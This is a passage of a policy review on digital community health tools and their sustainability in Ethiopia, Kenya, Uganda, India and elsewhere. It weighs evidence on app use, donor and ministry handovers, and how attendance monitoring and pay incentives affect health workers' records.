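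These differences are large, but the survey covered only five districts with eCHIS and had no figures from before the app arrived, so those districts may already have been ahead. They had also received support from JSI's project, so the app may not have been the only change. The researchers included staff of JSI and of the foundation that funded the project, and they did not report how much the workers used the app. *Digitalizing the community health information system improved women's retention*, a non-randomised study in northwest Ethiopia, found that more women stayed in maternal care after digitisation. This contrasts with the larger survey, which found no clear difference in antenatal or postnatal care. The Ethiopian app may well have improved some services, but nobody has yet separated its effect from that of the support around it.

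### Kenya: what keeps workers using the app

Kenya piloted its eCHIS in Kisumu county in 2021 and had extended it to all 47 counties by mid-2025. In March and April 2024, Kagiri and colleagues interviewed 12 community health promoters, six of the assistants who supervise them and four county managers in Kisumu, Kakamega and Migori. These three counties in western Kenya had used the system for more than 17 months, so the problems the interviewees described had continued after the launch.

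The promoters liked much about eCHIS. They no longer had to carry heavy registers or add up monthly totals by hand, and they could enter data without a signal and send it later. One promoter also benefited from the data she had entered. She used the app to list all the children under five in her households, then visited them to check whether their vitamin A doses were up to date.

Much of the support that kept promoters using the app came from outside it. Supervisors used the dashboard to find and help promoters who were struggling, and promoters answered one another's questions in WhatsApp groups. The phone network did not charge for eCHIS data, and the programme arranged insurance and repairs for the phones. A monthly stipend encouraged promoters, though they considered it too small, and some missed visits because of other paid work.

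Kagiri and colleagues also report that repeated training made workers more confident than a single course did. This is plausible, but their comparison is unclear. They contrast counties that had used eCHIS for a long time with counties that had used it for less than a year, but all three counties in the study had used it for more than 17 months.

The support was uneven. Some promoters had five days of training and others two. A county manager interviewed by Ireri and colleagues said that promoters could take a broken phone to the network's customer care desk, but one promoter in the 2024 interviews waited weeks for a replacement. Promoters had free data, but if one had borrowed airtime from the phone company, her records would not synchronise until she repaid the loan.

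The design of the forms and reports also caused difficulties. The registration form required a phone number and a national identity number for the head of the household. If that person had neither, the promoter could not save the record and went back to the book. The dashboards updated late and showed conflicting figures. One interviewee said that the promoters' individual visit counts always added up to more than the official monthly summary.

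Some households did not want to tell a promoter about stigmatised or chronic illnesses, however she recorded the answers. Heavy workloads and floods prevented visits. When a phone failed, some promoters returned to paper and never entered those records in eCHIS, so the database was missing visits they had made.

The study can identify these problems but can't rank them. It relies on the accounts of 22 people, whom county health officials invited to take part, and doesn't use usage logs. The article also attributes some identical remarks to different interviewees in different places, so it would be unwise to count how many people held a view.

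A larger survey also found enthusiasm for the tool but weak support for using it. Muriithi, Arasa and Mutetei (2026), in *Implementation process and acceptability of the electronic community health information system*, questioned 270 promoters and 40 supervisors in five counties between July and November 2024. More than 97% considered eCHIS useful and about 72% agreed that they had enough training, but only 46% agreed that they had enough financial and technical support to implement it. In the article's text, over 99% preferred eCHIS to paper, but in a table the same share preferred paper. The text is more consistent with the other answers. Supervisors helped recruit the participants, which may have encouraged favourable replies.

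Muriithi and colleagues did not measure how often people used eCHIS, and the available national figures are hard to interpret because neither source defines use. Ireri and colleagues report 95% "utilization", and *Kenya's eCHIS*, an undated article from Exemplars in Global Health, says that about 90% of workers use the tool regularly. A promoter who opened the app once a month might count as a user in either. Both sources are also close to the programme. Ministry officials co-authored the first, and the second relies on the ministry and on Medic, the non-profit that helped develop the system.

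In July 2026, President William Ruto said that Nairobi County's promoters had registered 810,590 households, 54% of the target (Gichigi 2026, *Ruto*). With 7,480 promoters, that is about 108 households each, against a target of about 200. Registration is only the first step, and the figure does not show what share of later visits the promoters recorded.

National averages may also hide large local differences. Muriithi and colleagues cite a study of two sub-counties in Migori that had the same software, in which workers in one were 14 times more likely to adopt eCHIS than workers in the other, though this figure may be an odds ratio.

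Use is probably higher in Kenya than it was in Ethiopia in 2022, given Kenya's free data, phone repairs and more active supervision. But the 95% and 50.1% figures measure different things. To compare the two countries, researchers would need to sample visits known to have happened and check how many the workers entered, and whether they entered them before leaving the patient.

### What better software could fix

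Developers could remove some of these faults themselves. Others would remain even if the app worked perfectly.

| Fault | What developers could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A household head has no phone or identity number | Let the worker save the record without them | Matching the household to clinic records may be harder |
| Dashboards give different totals | Calculate both from the same records | Visits that nobody entered |
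| The patient waits while the tablet loads | Shorten the forms and make the app lighter | Old or damaged tablets |
| An airtime loan blocks synchronisation | Keep the records safely on the phone | The phone company has to change its rule |
| The phone breaks | Restore the records on a new phone | Someone has to supply the new phone |
| The ministry also requires paper | Produce the reports automatically | The ministry has to accept them |
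| A family will not disclose an illness | Limit who can see the answer | The family has to trust the worker |
| Two workers serve 8,000 households | Reduce the time per entry | There are still two workers |

AI would not change the right-hand column much. *AI to transform eCHIS as Kenya, Zanzibar lead digital community health shift* (Owuor, 2025) reports that experts expect AI to bring predictive analytics to eCHIS. But a model that used eCHIS data to choose which families a promoter should visit first would miss families whose records exist only in her notebook.

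The requirement to keep paper records is the hardest of these faults to fix, because paper is also the backup. If a ministry abolished paper while phones still took weeks to replace, some workers would have no records. But if workers must keep using paper indefinitely, the app never saves them time. Bogale and colleagues suggest that Ethiopia might do better to release all parts of the app together, so that workers could stop using paper entirely. This would end double entry sooner, but workers would need more training at once, and four to six days had already left many unsure of the first stage. A serious software fault would also affect every service instead of a few.

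Faster repairs would make it safer to give up paper under either plan. In Kenya, promoters report technical problems to their supervisor, who passes the difficult ones to the county. Muriithi and colleagues found that help usually had to come from the national government, which could take weeks or months. They recommend hiring more technical staff in the counties and sub-counties.

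## What happens when funders, ministries and suppliers want different things?

Donors, ministries and software suppliers usually control the money for the phone repairs that Kenya's promoters wait for, and decide when Ethiopia's workers may stop using paper. They may want different things from the same tool. A donor needs results to report before its grant ends, a ministry needs national totals, and a supplier needs its next contract. Any of them can shut down a tool that health workers find useful.

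### Uganda's halt on new pilots

By 2010 aid organisations were running so many mobile health pilots in Uganda that a map of them became notorious. *Establishing Standards to Evaluate the Impact of Integrating Digital Health* (Labrique, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the map and reports that the projects had little coordination and few ways to share information, and that the government lacked the technical staff to take them over.

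In *A Ugandan mHealth Moratorium Is a Good Thing*, McCann (2012), a software developer at UNICEF Uganda, described a "gold-rush frenzy" in which each organisation tried to give a few village volunteers its own brand of phone and app. When asked at a meeting with the health ministry about linking its application to others, one organisation said that it had a relational database, so "in theory, yes". Most programs store their data in such a database, so having one doesn't mean the application can easily link to others. To combine two projects' records of drug shortages, for example, people have to match the projects' codes for each clinic and drug and agree whether a "shortage" means no tablets today or none at some point during the week.

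The organisations were responding to incentives, not just being careless. One reader replied to McCann that health money in East Africa comes from many sources, and that funders will reasonably want some control over the information they pay to collect. A funder that must report on its own malaria project gains little by spending part of the grant on compatibility with other projects.

In 2012 the ministry halted new projects. According to *Beyond Pilotitis*, it required future projects to prioritize sustainability and interoperability (the ability to exchange data with other systems), and to follow its data requirements and rules on computer use.

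mTrac was one of the few projects that the ministry approved for expansion during the halt. Each week, health facility staff used their own phones to text in counts of diseases, malaria treatments and drug stocks. Each message began with a keyword for one part of the ministry's existing paper form. District officials checked the figures, which then went into DHIS2, the national database. By March 2013, mTrac covered every government facility in all 112 districts.

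mTrac fitted the ministry's requirements well, but it still depended on other people's money and supplies. Setting it up cost about US$4.5 million, mostly from international donors. The ministry took over some of the running costs, such as internet connections and software maintenance, but not the text messages. Village volunteers also began to report their stocks of malaria drugs and antibiotics. The national supply chain could not respond to the shortages they reported, so the organisers suspended that part of the system.

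Centralisation also had critics. Another reader described a neighbouring country where the health ministry made every province adopt DHIS2 before the ministry could support them. A remote district had to replace a regional system that it had used very effectively with an unfinished one that its staff did not trust. This is a single anonymous account, but it shows how a rule against fragmentation can remove a tool that works. McCann's enthusiasm should also be discounted somewhat because his employer, UNICEF, had developed the software on which mTrac was built.

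The 2012 halt did not solve the problem. ICTworks' *Moving From e-Chaos to Uganda's New Digital Health Strategy* (2023) reports that Uganda had piloted more than 50 digital health innovations over the previous decade, so most must have come after the halt. Many were now redundant, and partners were still reluctant to connect their projects to the national systems. Separate systems for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, supported by the Global Fund and PEPFAR, the US government's HIV programme, had become isolated stores of data. The government again called for an end to pilots. It probably had to repeat the demand partly because the ministry could refuse to approve projects but had not replaced the donors' money.

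### India's app for Anganwadi workers

India's Common Application Software (CAS), the app for Anganwadi workers, started with the government support that most Ugandan pilots lacked. A national ministry helped pay for it and required workers to use it.

The design of CAS drew on a trial in Saharsa, a district of Bihar. The Gates Foundation led the trial with CARE India, a charity, and Dimagi, a software company, according to Early Childhood Matters. Scroll.in's *A new app is failing India’s fight against child malnutrition* reports that the central government hired Dimagi in 2016 to build a national app in partnership with the foundation. The foundation and the Ministry of Women and Child Development funded CAS, and the World Bank lent money for the wider nutrition project that included it.

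Dimagi built the app on its open-source platform, CommCare. It replaced nearly all of the worker's paper registers, so officially she did not have to record everything twice. It reminded her which families were due for a visit, plotted each child's growth and had short videos for her to show mothers. Gopalakrishnan, Buback and colleagues interviewed 32 workers in two states for *Using mHealth to improve health care delivery in India* (2020). The workers felt that the app had raised their standing in the village, but the mothers and pregnant women they served had more mixed views.

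CAS grew quickly. About 354,000 Anganwadi centres were using it in June 2019. By March 2020 it had reached 606,278 workers in 24 states, according to the World Bank's *India* (2020), a status report on the nutrition project. That was still less than half of the country's centres.

### What the app changed

In *Can digitally enabling community health and nutrition workers improve services delivery*, Patil, Nimmagadda and colleagues evaluated CAS in Bihar and in Madhya Pradesh, where services were stronger. They could not randomise because the government had already decided which districts would get the app. Instead, they used census data to estimate how likely each village was to be in a CAS district, and paired villages with similar likelihoods, one with the app and one without.

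The researchers surveyed these villages in 2017, before workers were using the app much, and again in 2019. The second survey covered 841 villages, 6,635 mothers of children under one and 2,398 pregnant women. Interviewers asked the women what visits and advice they had received in the previous three months, and compared the answers with the programme's guidelines. The effects below are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

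| Outcome | Madhya Pradesh, without CAS | Effect of CAS | Bihar, without CAS | Effect of CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers who had enough home visits | 42% | +8.3 (4.1 to 12.5) | 24% | +7.9 (4.1 to 11.6) |
| Mothers who recalled at least half the advice due to them | 28% | +11.5 (7.0 to 16.0) | 9% | +8.0 (5.3 to 10.7) |
| Pregnant women who had enough home visits | 55% | +3 (−4 to 11) | 26% | +3 (−3 to 9) |

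In Bihar, about 8 more mothers in every 100 had enough visits, but about 68 in 100 still did not. Pregnant women gained less. In Madhya Pradesh, the share who recalled at least half of the advice they should have received was 9 percentage points higher, but the study reports no such gain in Bihar. Patil and colleagues suggest that reminders help most when the schedule is complicated. The visits a mother needs change as her baby grows, whereas a woman in the last three months of pregnancy needs only one, which a worker can remember without an app.

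The app also had a larger effect where services were weak. In Bihar, the share of mothers who said the worker had weighed their child or talked to them about the child's growth rose by 22 percentage points, more than doubling. It did not rise in Madhya Pradesh, where weighing was already more common.

CAS could not supply anything outside the worker's control. More mothers heard how to use the food rations, but the number who received rations did not rise, because that depended on state and district supply chains. Mothers also did not change how they fed their infants. The earlier trial in Bihar had found better feeding as well as more visits, so part of the pilot's benefit did not carry over to the national programme.

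The results for visits and advice are fairly convincing, since they barely changed when the researchers adjusted for differences between the villages. But the confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the researchers treated villages, or pairs of villages, as independent, even though whole districts either had the app or did not and only a handful of districts took part. Anything else that set one district apart, such as an energetic local official, could look like an effect of CAS. The Gates Foundation, which had helped to create the app, paid for the evaluation and commented on its design and draft, though the researchers made the final decisions.

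### A working tool that the ministry dropped

In September 2020 the CAS server stopped working, and Anganwadi workers lost access to their records. The government gave no public explanation at the time, according to Scroll.in. That November the World Bank reported that the dashboard had been down since the beginning of September "due to administrative issues", so the Bank could give figures only up to March.

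On those figures the app was doing well. About 81% of workers had made at least 60% of their target home visits, and the project had aimed for 50% of workers to do so. This is weaker evidence than the mothers' answers, because it comes from the workers' own entries, and the app used such entries to decide who qualified for a performance payment. But a ministry official who looked only at the project's targets would have seen no reason to stop.

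In March 2022, the minister explained why CAS had been replaced, in a reply to parliament recorded in the Ministry of Women and Child Development's *Funds for POSHAN Abhiyaan* (2022). CAS had "posed operational challenges", which the minister did not specify, and was "mainly a data entry interface" that could generate few reports. Its successor, Poshan Tracker, allowed real-time monitoring of centres, workers and the people they served.

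NCEG (2024), a set of official slides for India's e-governance awards, describes CAS differently, as a job aid centred on the Anganwadi worker. But it lists the lack of real-time reporting among the app's shortcomings, which was also the minister's complaint. The complaint had some basis, because the original plan for CAS included an app for supervisors, dashboards for officials and a way to report supply problems, and none of these was working in the areas Patil and colleagues studied. Some reporting must have worked by 2020, though, since the World Bank was relying on the dashboard.

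Another official complaint was that CAS had no link to the health ministry's system for tracking mothers and children. India Education Diary's *Digitisation of Anganwadi Centres (AWCS)* reproduces what appears to be a ministry statement of this complaint, which also notes that CAS covered only 351 districts. The statement describes CAS as still running and Poshan Tracker as already planned. If that is accurate, the ministry was planning a replacement before it gave up CAS, so a broken server can't fully explain the switch.

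These complaints explain why officials wanted a different system, but not why the ministry replaced CAS instead of adding the missing reports, or why workers lost the old data. Cost is not an obvious reason, because the new app would also need phones, phone credit and training. Scroll.in reports that the government had spent 6.43 billion rupees on these for CAS by November 2019. The ministry put its spending on hosting CAS at 105 million rupees, less than 2% of that sum.

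Workers in Mumbai told Scroll.in that CAS, which sent them reminders and showed each child's history, had been more useful to them than its replacement. An official in Madhya Pradesh said it had also let workers enter data without a signal. A comparison of the two apps' national dashboards would not show any of this.

The decision also undermined an argument for abolishing paper. A donor's representative had told Singh and colleagues, who studied five Indian tools, including CAS, that a ministry would find it hard to remove a digital system once the paper registers had gone. In practice, the difficulty fell on the workers rather than the ministry. Some in Mumbai had kept their registers even though the app was designed to replace them. This double entry had seemed a waste of time, but it was the only reason they could carry on working after September 2020.

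CAS was a sustainability failure in Heeks's terms, but an unusual one, because use had not dwindled and the evidence of benefit was better than for most such tools. The article by Patil and colleagues came out after the withdrawal, although the team had kept the government informed of its progress. In *Mobile health interventions*, Pal also set out to estimate the app's effect on 18 services, and by then described the app as "short-lived". A good evaluation can show whether a tool helps mothers, but a ministry may choose between tools on other grounds.

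The app's end did not count heavily against the wider project either. The World Bank's completion report, *India* (2023), rated the project's outcome as satisfactory. That rating is defensible, since the programme also trained workers and ran community campaigns, but it does not show that the project's main piece of software was gone.

### The handover from donor to government

Singh and colleagues studied why some Indian tools spread and what would keep them going. They looked at CAS, ANMOL and TeCHO+, along with Mobile Academy (a telephone audio course for ASHAs) and an app that auxiliary nurse-midwives use to screen adults for chronic diseases. They interviewed 19 people in 2019 and 2020, most of whom had built or introduced the tools.

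All five tools had spread with substantial help from outside government. Respondents agreed that a major donor had to pay for the early stages, because these are expensive and donors can move faster than ministries. Someone then has to take over the server, repairs, training and software updates. The organisation implementing the chronic disease app did not intend to stay for ever, but it had no realistic exit plan that the health ministry had agreed to.

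The main obstacle to a handover was often government purchasing. An official who signs a large contract for phones or servers may have to defend it years later, so it is safer to sign nothing. Respondents said that money was not the difficulty, and one remarked that contracts could move very quickly when an official saw a chance of personal gain. The World Bank's 2020 report also blamed administrative problems with buying smartphones, measuring devices and consultants' services for delays to CAS in five states, and said that the delays had begun before the pandemic.

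Some respondents proposed that the government do its own buying from the first day, even while a donor pays for much of the work. Officials would then have a working contract before the donor left, and nobody would come to expect the donor to always supply the phones. But a new project would start more slowly, which is awkward for a donor with a three-year grant.

A tool also needs money set aside for it in the government's budget each year. One respondent thought donors "get bored" and move on to the next project, while their staff worry about their own careers. But another respondent pointed out that a government can also cancel a programme it pays for, and CAS is a clear example. By January 2022, Indian states had bought about 1.1 million smartphones under the nutrition programme for roughly 8.9 billion rupees, according to the Ministry of Women and Child Development. The budget for phones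 continued after the app that many states had first bought them for was gone.

Individual officials mattered a great deal. A donor said CAS moved forward because it had "the right guy for the job" in government, and a supplier said he could push it through the bureaucracy. Because such people change posts or leave after an election, respondents advised suppliers to build relationships with the lower-level officials who run the programme day to day. The Mobile Academy team spent months "walking the corridors" of the National Health Mission to build these relationships.

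Rivalry between ministries was harder to manage. People who had tried to connect CAS to the health ministry's system blamed "egos" and "turf protection", and said each ministry wanted to absorb the other's system. A similar problem arose between levels of government. States such as Tamil Nadu and Kerala had their own systems and hesitated to adopt the national app for chronic diseases. Gujarat's TeCHO+ worked only with Gujarat's database and could not be used elsewhere.

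Singh and colleagues observe that respondents did not put much emphasis on continued engagement with health workers, strong evidence or good data governance (rules on consent, privacy and access), although other research treats all three as critical for keeping a tool going. One official admitted that workers were "not really" obtaining informed consent from the people whose data they entered. Another said that "someone sitting in Delhi" had made ANMOL to produce better data for central officials.

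These things may still matter. The respondents were describing how tools had spread, and a tool can spread without its users' approval if they have to use it. The researchers did not interview any health workers, who would presumably have mentioned these things more often.

The study also shows how hard it is to predict which tools will last. Published in July 2021, it described all five tools as "on track to be sustained", although the CAS server had stopped ten months earlier. Singh and colleagues acknowledged that their conclusions about sustainability were speculative and needed a longer study. Their account of how the tools spread is better supported, because the people they interviewed had watched it happen.

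### The US aid freeze of 2025

Handover plans assume that a donor will leave gradually. In January 2025 the US government froze most of its foreign aid, and many projects had to stop work within days. Later that year it closed the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had paid for much of the health data that poorer countries use.

One of the largest losses was the Demographic and Health Surveys Program. USAID had funded it since 1984, and it had helped about 90 countries interview households about births, deaths, vaccination and nutrition. It stopped work in February 2025, with surveys still under way. *Beyond Pilotitis* noted in 2017 that countries still relied heavily on such surveys when they needed good data quickly, because their routine systems were deficient. Researchers could also use the surveys to check the figures that health workers report. Without them, a ministry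 is less likely to notice when a dashboard is wrong.

PEPFAR also shut users out of its data systems in late January, including the database where it collected results from the clinics and organisations it funded. That database ran on DHIS2, which is free software, but people who needed the records still lost access because the donor controlled the server.

Neither case involves an app that a community health worker carries. The freeze did not affect every system equally, because a tool's exposure depends on which bills the donor pays. In Uganda, the ministry was paying for mTrac's internet connections and software maintenance by 2017, but somebody else was paying for the text messages that carried the data. A donor's departure could stop the reports even if the ministry's database kept running. A ministry can find such weaknesses by listing every recurring cost and who pays it, which is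 much easier before a freeze than during one.

### Why DHIS2 and OpenMRS lasted

Some systems have outlived many grants and ministers. DHIS2 grew out of software from South Africa in 1996, when activists and health officials, working with University of Oslo researchers, wanted to reduce the health care inequalities left by apartheid. It was in use in 47 countries by 2017, according to *Beyond Pilotitis*, and in 67 by 2020, according to Mathur, Purkayastha and Gichoya (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Global Health*. OpenMRS, a medical record system first designed for HIV patients, had spread to hundreds of health facilities in 42 countries, according to the 2020 source.

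Mathur and colleagues attribute the success of both systems largely to their open-source communities. Anyone may use and change the code, and a network of developers and health organisations provides the support that a company would otherwise sell. They also credit low cost, training, and designing the systems with their future users. Many of OpenMRS's developers were medical professionals.

These advantages are plausible, but other cases suggest that none is enough to keep a system going and some are not necessary. CAS ended even though it was built on an open-source platform. Open code helps most when a supplier leaves and someone else wants to continue its work, but in India the ministry did not want to continue.

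China's disease reporting system is a useful test of the other explanations. The government spent about US$100 million building it after the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003. Users had little say, since the law required hospitals to report and officials gave them standard software. By the end of 2010 it was running in 68,000 facilities, and *Beyond Pilotitis* describes it as still in use years later. Staff had to enter the same patients again in their hospital's own system, and many complained about the workload. A determined government with enough money can evidently keep a system running without satisfying the people who enter the data.

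Lack of training is a doubtful explanation too. *Beyond Pilotitis* cites a study of facility staff in South Africa that found 64% had poor numerical skills, even though thousands of workers had received training and DHIS2 had been in use since 1999. The problem for OpenMRS was keeping developers, who each took nearly two years to train. By then, better-paying employers were often recruiting them.

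A simpler explanation for DHIS2's success is that it gives ministries and funders the district totals they both want. In Uganda the ministry made DHIS2 the only approved national system in January 2011 and extended it to every district by July 2012. The share of monthly outpatient reports that were complete then rose from 36% to 85%. Norway's aid agency, PEPFAR and the Global Fund all supported the software, so no single country had to fund it alone.

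This explanation fits OpenMRS less well, because OpenMRS holds the records of individual patients, which clinics need more than ministries do. But HIV programmes must follow the same patients for years, so their funders had a reason to want such records, and they had the money to pay for them. If so, OpenMRS may be more exposed than DHIS2 to a fall in HIV funding. This is an inference from how OpenMRS began, and Mathur and colleagues do not test it.

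A more basic limitation of their comparison is that they chose DHIS2 and OpenMRS because these systems had succeeded, and did not look at open-source projects that had failed. Both are also platforms that many countries can adapt, whereas CAS was one ministry's application. When India withdrew CAS, the underlying platform, CommCare, continued elsewhere. Similarly, a country could abandon its own version of DHIS2 while the worldwide total kept rising. To find out what keeps a system in use, researchers would have to follow individual installations, including those that ministries and clinics gave up.

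Even where a system has lasted, its benefits can vary between districts. In Uganda, the districts where more than 90% of reports arrived were those that actively used the data, while drug shortages were common in many districts where few reports arrived. DHIS2 was available to all of them. National officials and funders largely determined whether the system survived, but a clinic's drug supply depended on someone in the district reading the report and having stock to send.

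## What happens when the tool also monitors and pays the worker?

A district official can use a report of missed visits to send help, or to judge the worker who wrote it. Monitoring her is reasonable in principle, because patients suffer when staff don't turn up. In 2002–2003, researchers made weekly visits to village health sub-centres in Udaipur district, in the Indian state of Rajasthan. They found the centres closed 56% of the time, and the nurse was on duty nearby in only 12% of those cases. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) reports these figures and the results of a later attempt to get the nurses to come to work.

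Community health workers are hard to monitor because they spend much of their day in people's homes. Often the only record of their work is the one they write themselves.

### How rewards and penalties change the record

Suppose an Anganwadi worker has 40 children to weigh each month, and she earns a bonus of 500 rupees if she records weights for at least 36 of them. She weighs 30, because the other families are away or busy. If she invents six weights, she gets the bonus. The safest number to invent is last month's weight plus a little, so a child who has been losing weight will appear in the app as growing normally. The district average hardly changes, and officials may never notice. But the record is useless for those six children, and children in hard-to-reach families may be the ones who most need checking.

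The bonus could instead persuade her to go back and weigh six more children, which is what the ministry wants. Her choice depends partly on how risky it is to invent the weights. If being punished means losing both the bonus and a month's honorarium of 4,500 rupees, she can expect to gain financially from inventing them as long as the chance of punishment is below 10%. Many workers would refuse to cheat whatever the risk, but a ministry that never checks the entries, or never punishes anyone, is relying entirely on their honesty.

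Her supervisor may not want to check either. If officials judge the supervisor by the same totals, an invented weight helps them both. A bonus can also distort work without any false entries, since a worker paid for recorded weights has less reason to spend an unpaid half hour advising a mother.

### Attendance in Udaipur

In Udaipur, a local charity called Seva Mandir monitored auxiliary nurse-midwives on government salaries, so the nurses did not report on themselves. Three times a day, each nurse had to stamp a register fixed to the wall of her sub-centre, using a tamper-proof machine that printed the date and time. Seva Mandir passed the results to the district health administration. A nurse who was absent on more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and if she did it again she would be suspended.

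Banerjee and colleagues ran two experiments. In the larger one, they randomly chose 33 of 72 single-nurse centres for monitoring every Monday, when all nurses were supposed to be at their centres. In the other, they monitored the second nurse at 16 of 28 two-nurse centres three days a week. They measured the results with unannounced visits, which did not depend on the stamps.

The scheme worked at first. In the single-nurse centres, monitored nurses were present at 59% of Monday checks from May to October 2006, compared with 30% for unmonitored nurses. From November 2006 to June 2007, both groups were present at 43% of checks. In the two-nurse centres, monitored nurses' attendance fell from over 60% in May 2006 to about 30% in July 2007.

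The official records showed more "exempt days", on which a nurse had permission to be elsewhere, and more days with a broken machine, but no matching rise in absence. Some of the machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. The number of official meetings had not increased, but nurses reported more surveys and immunisation work in the field, where nobody could check on them. Their supervisors at the primary health centres could have rejected these excuses but did not.

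Banerjee and colleagues think the health officials could not refuse a scheme that came from the head of the district, but the nurses were also pressing them to end it. Granting exemptions satisfied both sides. The officials did not share their lists of exempt days, so the researchers could not tell whether supervisors were offering the excuses or just accepting them. Either way, few nurses lost pay in the later months, although the rules had not changed.

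Even while more nurses were coming to work, they did not treat more patients. Villagers may have given up on the centres, or needed more time to notice the change. Many people also suspected the nurses of being interested only in sterilisation.

### Fingerprints in Karnataka

The southern Indian state of Karnataka tried a more advanced system on a larger scale. In *The devil is in the details*, Dhaliwal and Hanna (2017) studied 322 primary health centres and randomly chose 140 to receive a fingerprint reader. Staff scanned a thumb when they arrived and when they left, and a phone sent the data to the state capital every day. Unlike in Udaipur, the government designed the scheme itself and intended to extend it statewide.

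The table compares the results with those from the single-nurse centres in Udaipur. The effects are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Staff | Present without monitoring | Effect of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Udaipur nurses, Mondays, first six months | 30% | +28 (−1 to 57) |
| Udaipur nurses, Mondays, next eight months | 43% | +3 (−18 to 23) |
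| Karnataka nurses, laboratory technicians and pharmacists | 40% | +7 (3 to 11) |
| Karnataka doctors | 31% | +1 (−4 to 7) |

The Udaipur intervals are very wide because the researchers made few checks on Mondays. The first effect is more convincing when all days of the week are included (24 points, with an interval of 6 to 43), and the stamped registers support the later decline. The Karnataka estimates are more precise and show a modest improvement among nurses and other junior staff, but no clear change among doctors.

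The state never seriously tried to deduct leave from absent staff. To do so, an official had to send the employee a written notice, wait for a reply, judge the excuse, get approval from a state director and then forward the request to another department. The sub-district officers in charge approved almost every request for exemption. They expected nurses to be present 23 or 24 days a month but doctors only 16. They had a practical reason to be lenient, since a fifth of the centres had at least one unfilled post for a doctor, and a doctor could easily find private work.

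If the threat of losing leave was empty, the nurses must have come in for another reason. Dhaliwal and Hanna suggest that they did not want their superiors to see them as delinquent. The nurses came mostly when the doctor was there too, which fits this explanation.

The fingerprint data were also a poor record of attendance. The equipment worked in only 66% of checks. In 43% of cases where researchers found a staff member at work, the machine had no fingerprint from that person all day. In about 7% of cases where the person was absent, it had recorded a full day's work. A government that used these data to dock pay automatically would have punished many people who had come to work.

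Patients may have benefited. Mothers near the monitored centres reported fewer babies born weighing under 2,500 grams, a fall of 4.6 percentage points from 17.7%, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 0.7. The same women paid more on average for their deliveries and were less likely to know which government benefits they could claim. Dhaliwal and Hanna think some staff may have charged patients more to make up for the stricter attendance rules. Staff at the monitored centres were less satisfied with their jobs, although nobody had lost leave.

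J-PAL's *Limits of technological solutions to provider monitoring* reports that Karnataka dropped its plan to extend the scheme. J-PAL is a research network that runs randomised trials on poverty, and Dhaliwal is its executive director. J-PAL's summary says overall attendance did not increase, which is true of doctors, but the trial found an increase among other staff. The decision was still defensible, since doctors' absence was a large part of the problem and the system needed constant upkeep.

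Biometric monitoring did better in Indian tuberculosis care, where it covered patients as well as staff. J-PAL notes that paying tuberculosis workers by results can encourage them to over-report cases if nobody monitors them. A randomised trial, *Biometric Tracking, Healthcare Provision, and Data Quality*, found that biometric tracking reduced this over-reporting and exposed treatment interruptions that workers had previously left out. Fewer patients interrupted their treatment, the effect lasted, and workers were no less satisfied. A likely reason for the better data is that a worker can't easily invent a visit if the patient has to be there to confirm it.

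### Feedback in Mali

In Yirimadio, on the edge of Mali's capital, supervisors used community health workers' figures to coach them, and did not tie pay to those figures. *Improving Community Health Worker performance by using a personalised feedback dashboard* (Whidden, Kayentao and colleagues, 2018) describes a randomised trial of 148 workers, all on a fixed monthly salary of about US$70. Each worker went door to door for at least two hours a day looking for sick people, and treated or referred those she found.

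Eight supervisors had supervision as their only job. Once a month, they spent about three hours on each worker. The supervisor first visited some of the worker's households alone to ask about her care, then watched her at work, and finally discussed it with her in private. For half of the workers, this discussion included a printed dashboard. It showed how many homes the worker had visited, the share of sick children she had treated within 24 hours of their first symptoms, and the share she had treated without an error, next to the best performer's figures.

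Over six months, the dashboard added about 40 home visits a month per worker (95% confidence interval 4 to 76), an increase of about 8% over the comparison group's average of 501. Prompt treatment rose by 4 percentage points and error-free treatment by 5, but both confidence intervals included zero. The extra visits did not obviously reduce quality, though the trial could not rule out a small decline.

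Visits in both groups rose much more than this over the study, from about 294 a month before the dashboard to 522 afterwards. Intensive supervision may have caused the increase, but Whidden and colleagues had no comparison group without it, and half the workers were new and still gaining experience.

Workers recorded their own visits on paper forms, so they could have exaggerated the counts. Each month, supervisors telephoned two randomly chosen households per worker, plus one patient or guardian, and found no false records. They made more than 2,600 household calls over nine months. If workers had invented 5% of their visits, supervisors should have found about 130 false ones. Widespread cheating therefore seems unlikely, although some families may have confirmed a visit out of politeness, and the callers were the workers' own supervisors.

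All eight supervisors valued the dashboard, saying it made feedback easier and showed them which problems many workers had in common. One such problem was children with diarrhoea not receiving zinc, which the dashboard counted as a treatment error although the cause was a national shortage. A supervisor who talks to the worker can find this out and not blame her. If the error count had determined her pay, she would have lost money for a shortage she could not control, or been tempted to record zinc she had not given.

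The trial did not test payment, so it does not show that feedback works better. Its supervision would also be expensive to copy, because it used one full-time supervisor for every 15 to 20 part-time workers. Feedback may not be enough without supervision. Whidden and colleagues cite a trial of an app that let Indian ASHAs track their own performance. ASHAs with the app made 21.5% more visits than those without it, but visits fell in both groups over time, which that trial's researchers attributed to a reduction in ordinary supervision.

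### Paying for data entry in Cameroon

Some programmes pay for the data entry itself. Bediang (2023), in *Implementing Clinical Information Systems in Sub-Saharan Africa*, describes a digital record system in the maternity department of Yaoundé Central Hospital, one of Cameroon's main referral hospitals. Its users were doctors, nurses and office staff rather than community workers, but they too had to keep paper registers alongside the digital system.

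Bediang's team followed most of the usual advice. It trained 80 people, recruited support staff, set up a group of users to guide the project and asked the heads of department to promote it. Staff were still reluctant to enter data, so the project began paying them a daily allowance to do it. The money ran out about six months after the system came into use, and staff stopped entering data.

In those six months they had recorded 960 consultations. The department registers about 20,000 patients a year, 65% of them through outpatient consultations, so it probably saw around 6,500 outpatients in that time. On that estimate, the system recorded about 15% of them, even while the project was paying.

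The project had other problems besides the end of the allowance. The hospital had a new director and never paid the third of the budget it had promised. The allowance also gave staff no reason of their own to want the records. Senior gynaecologists gave their passwords to residents and students, who entered the data for them, so the name on a record was not necessarily that of the person who wrote it. The project planned to hire medical secretaries to enter the data but could not afford them. If it had hired them, data entry would have been somebody's paid job instead of an extra task that needed a bonus.

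### India's Poshan Tracker

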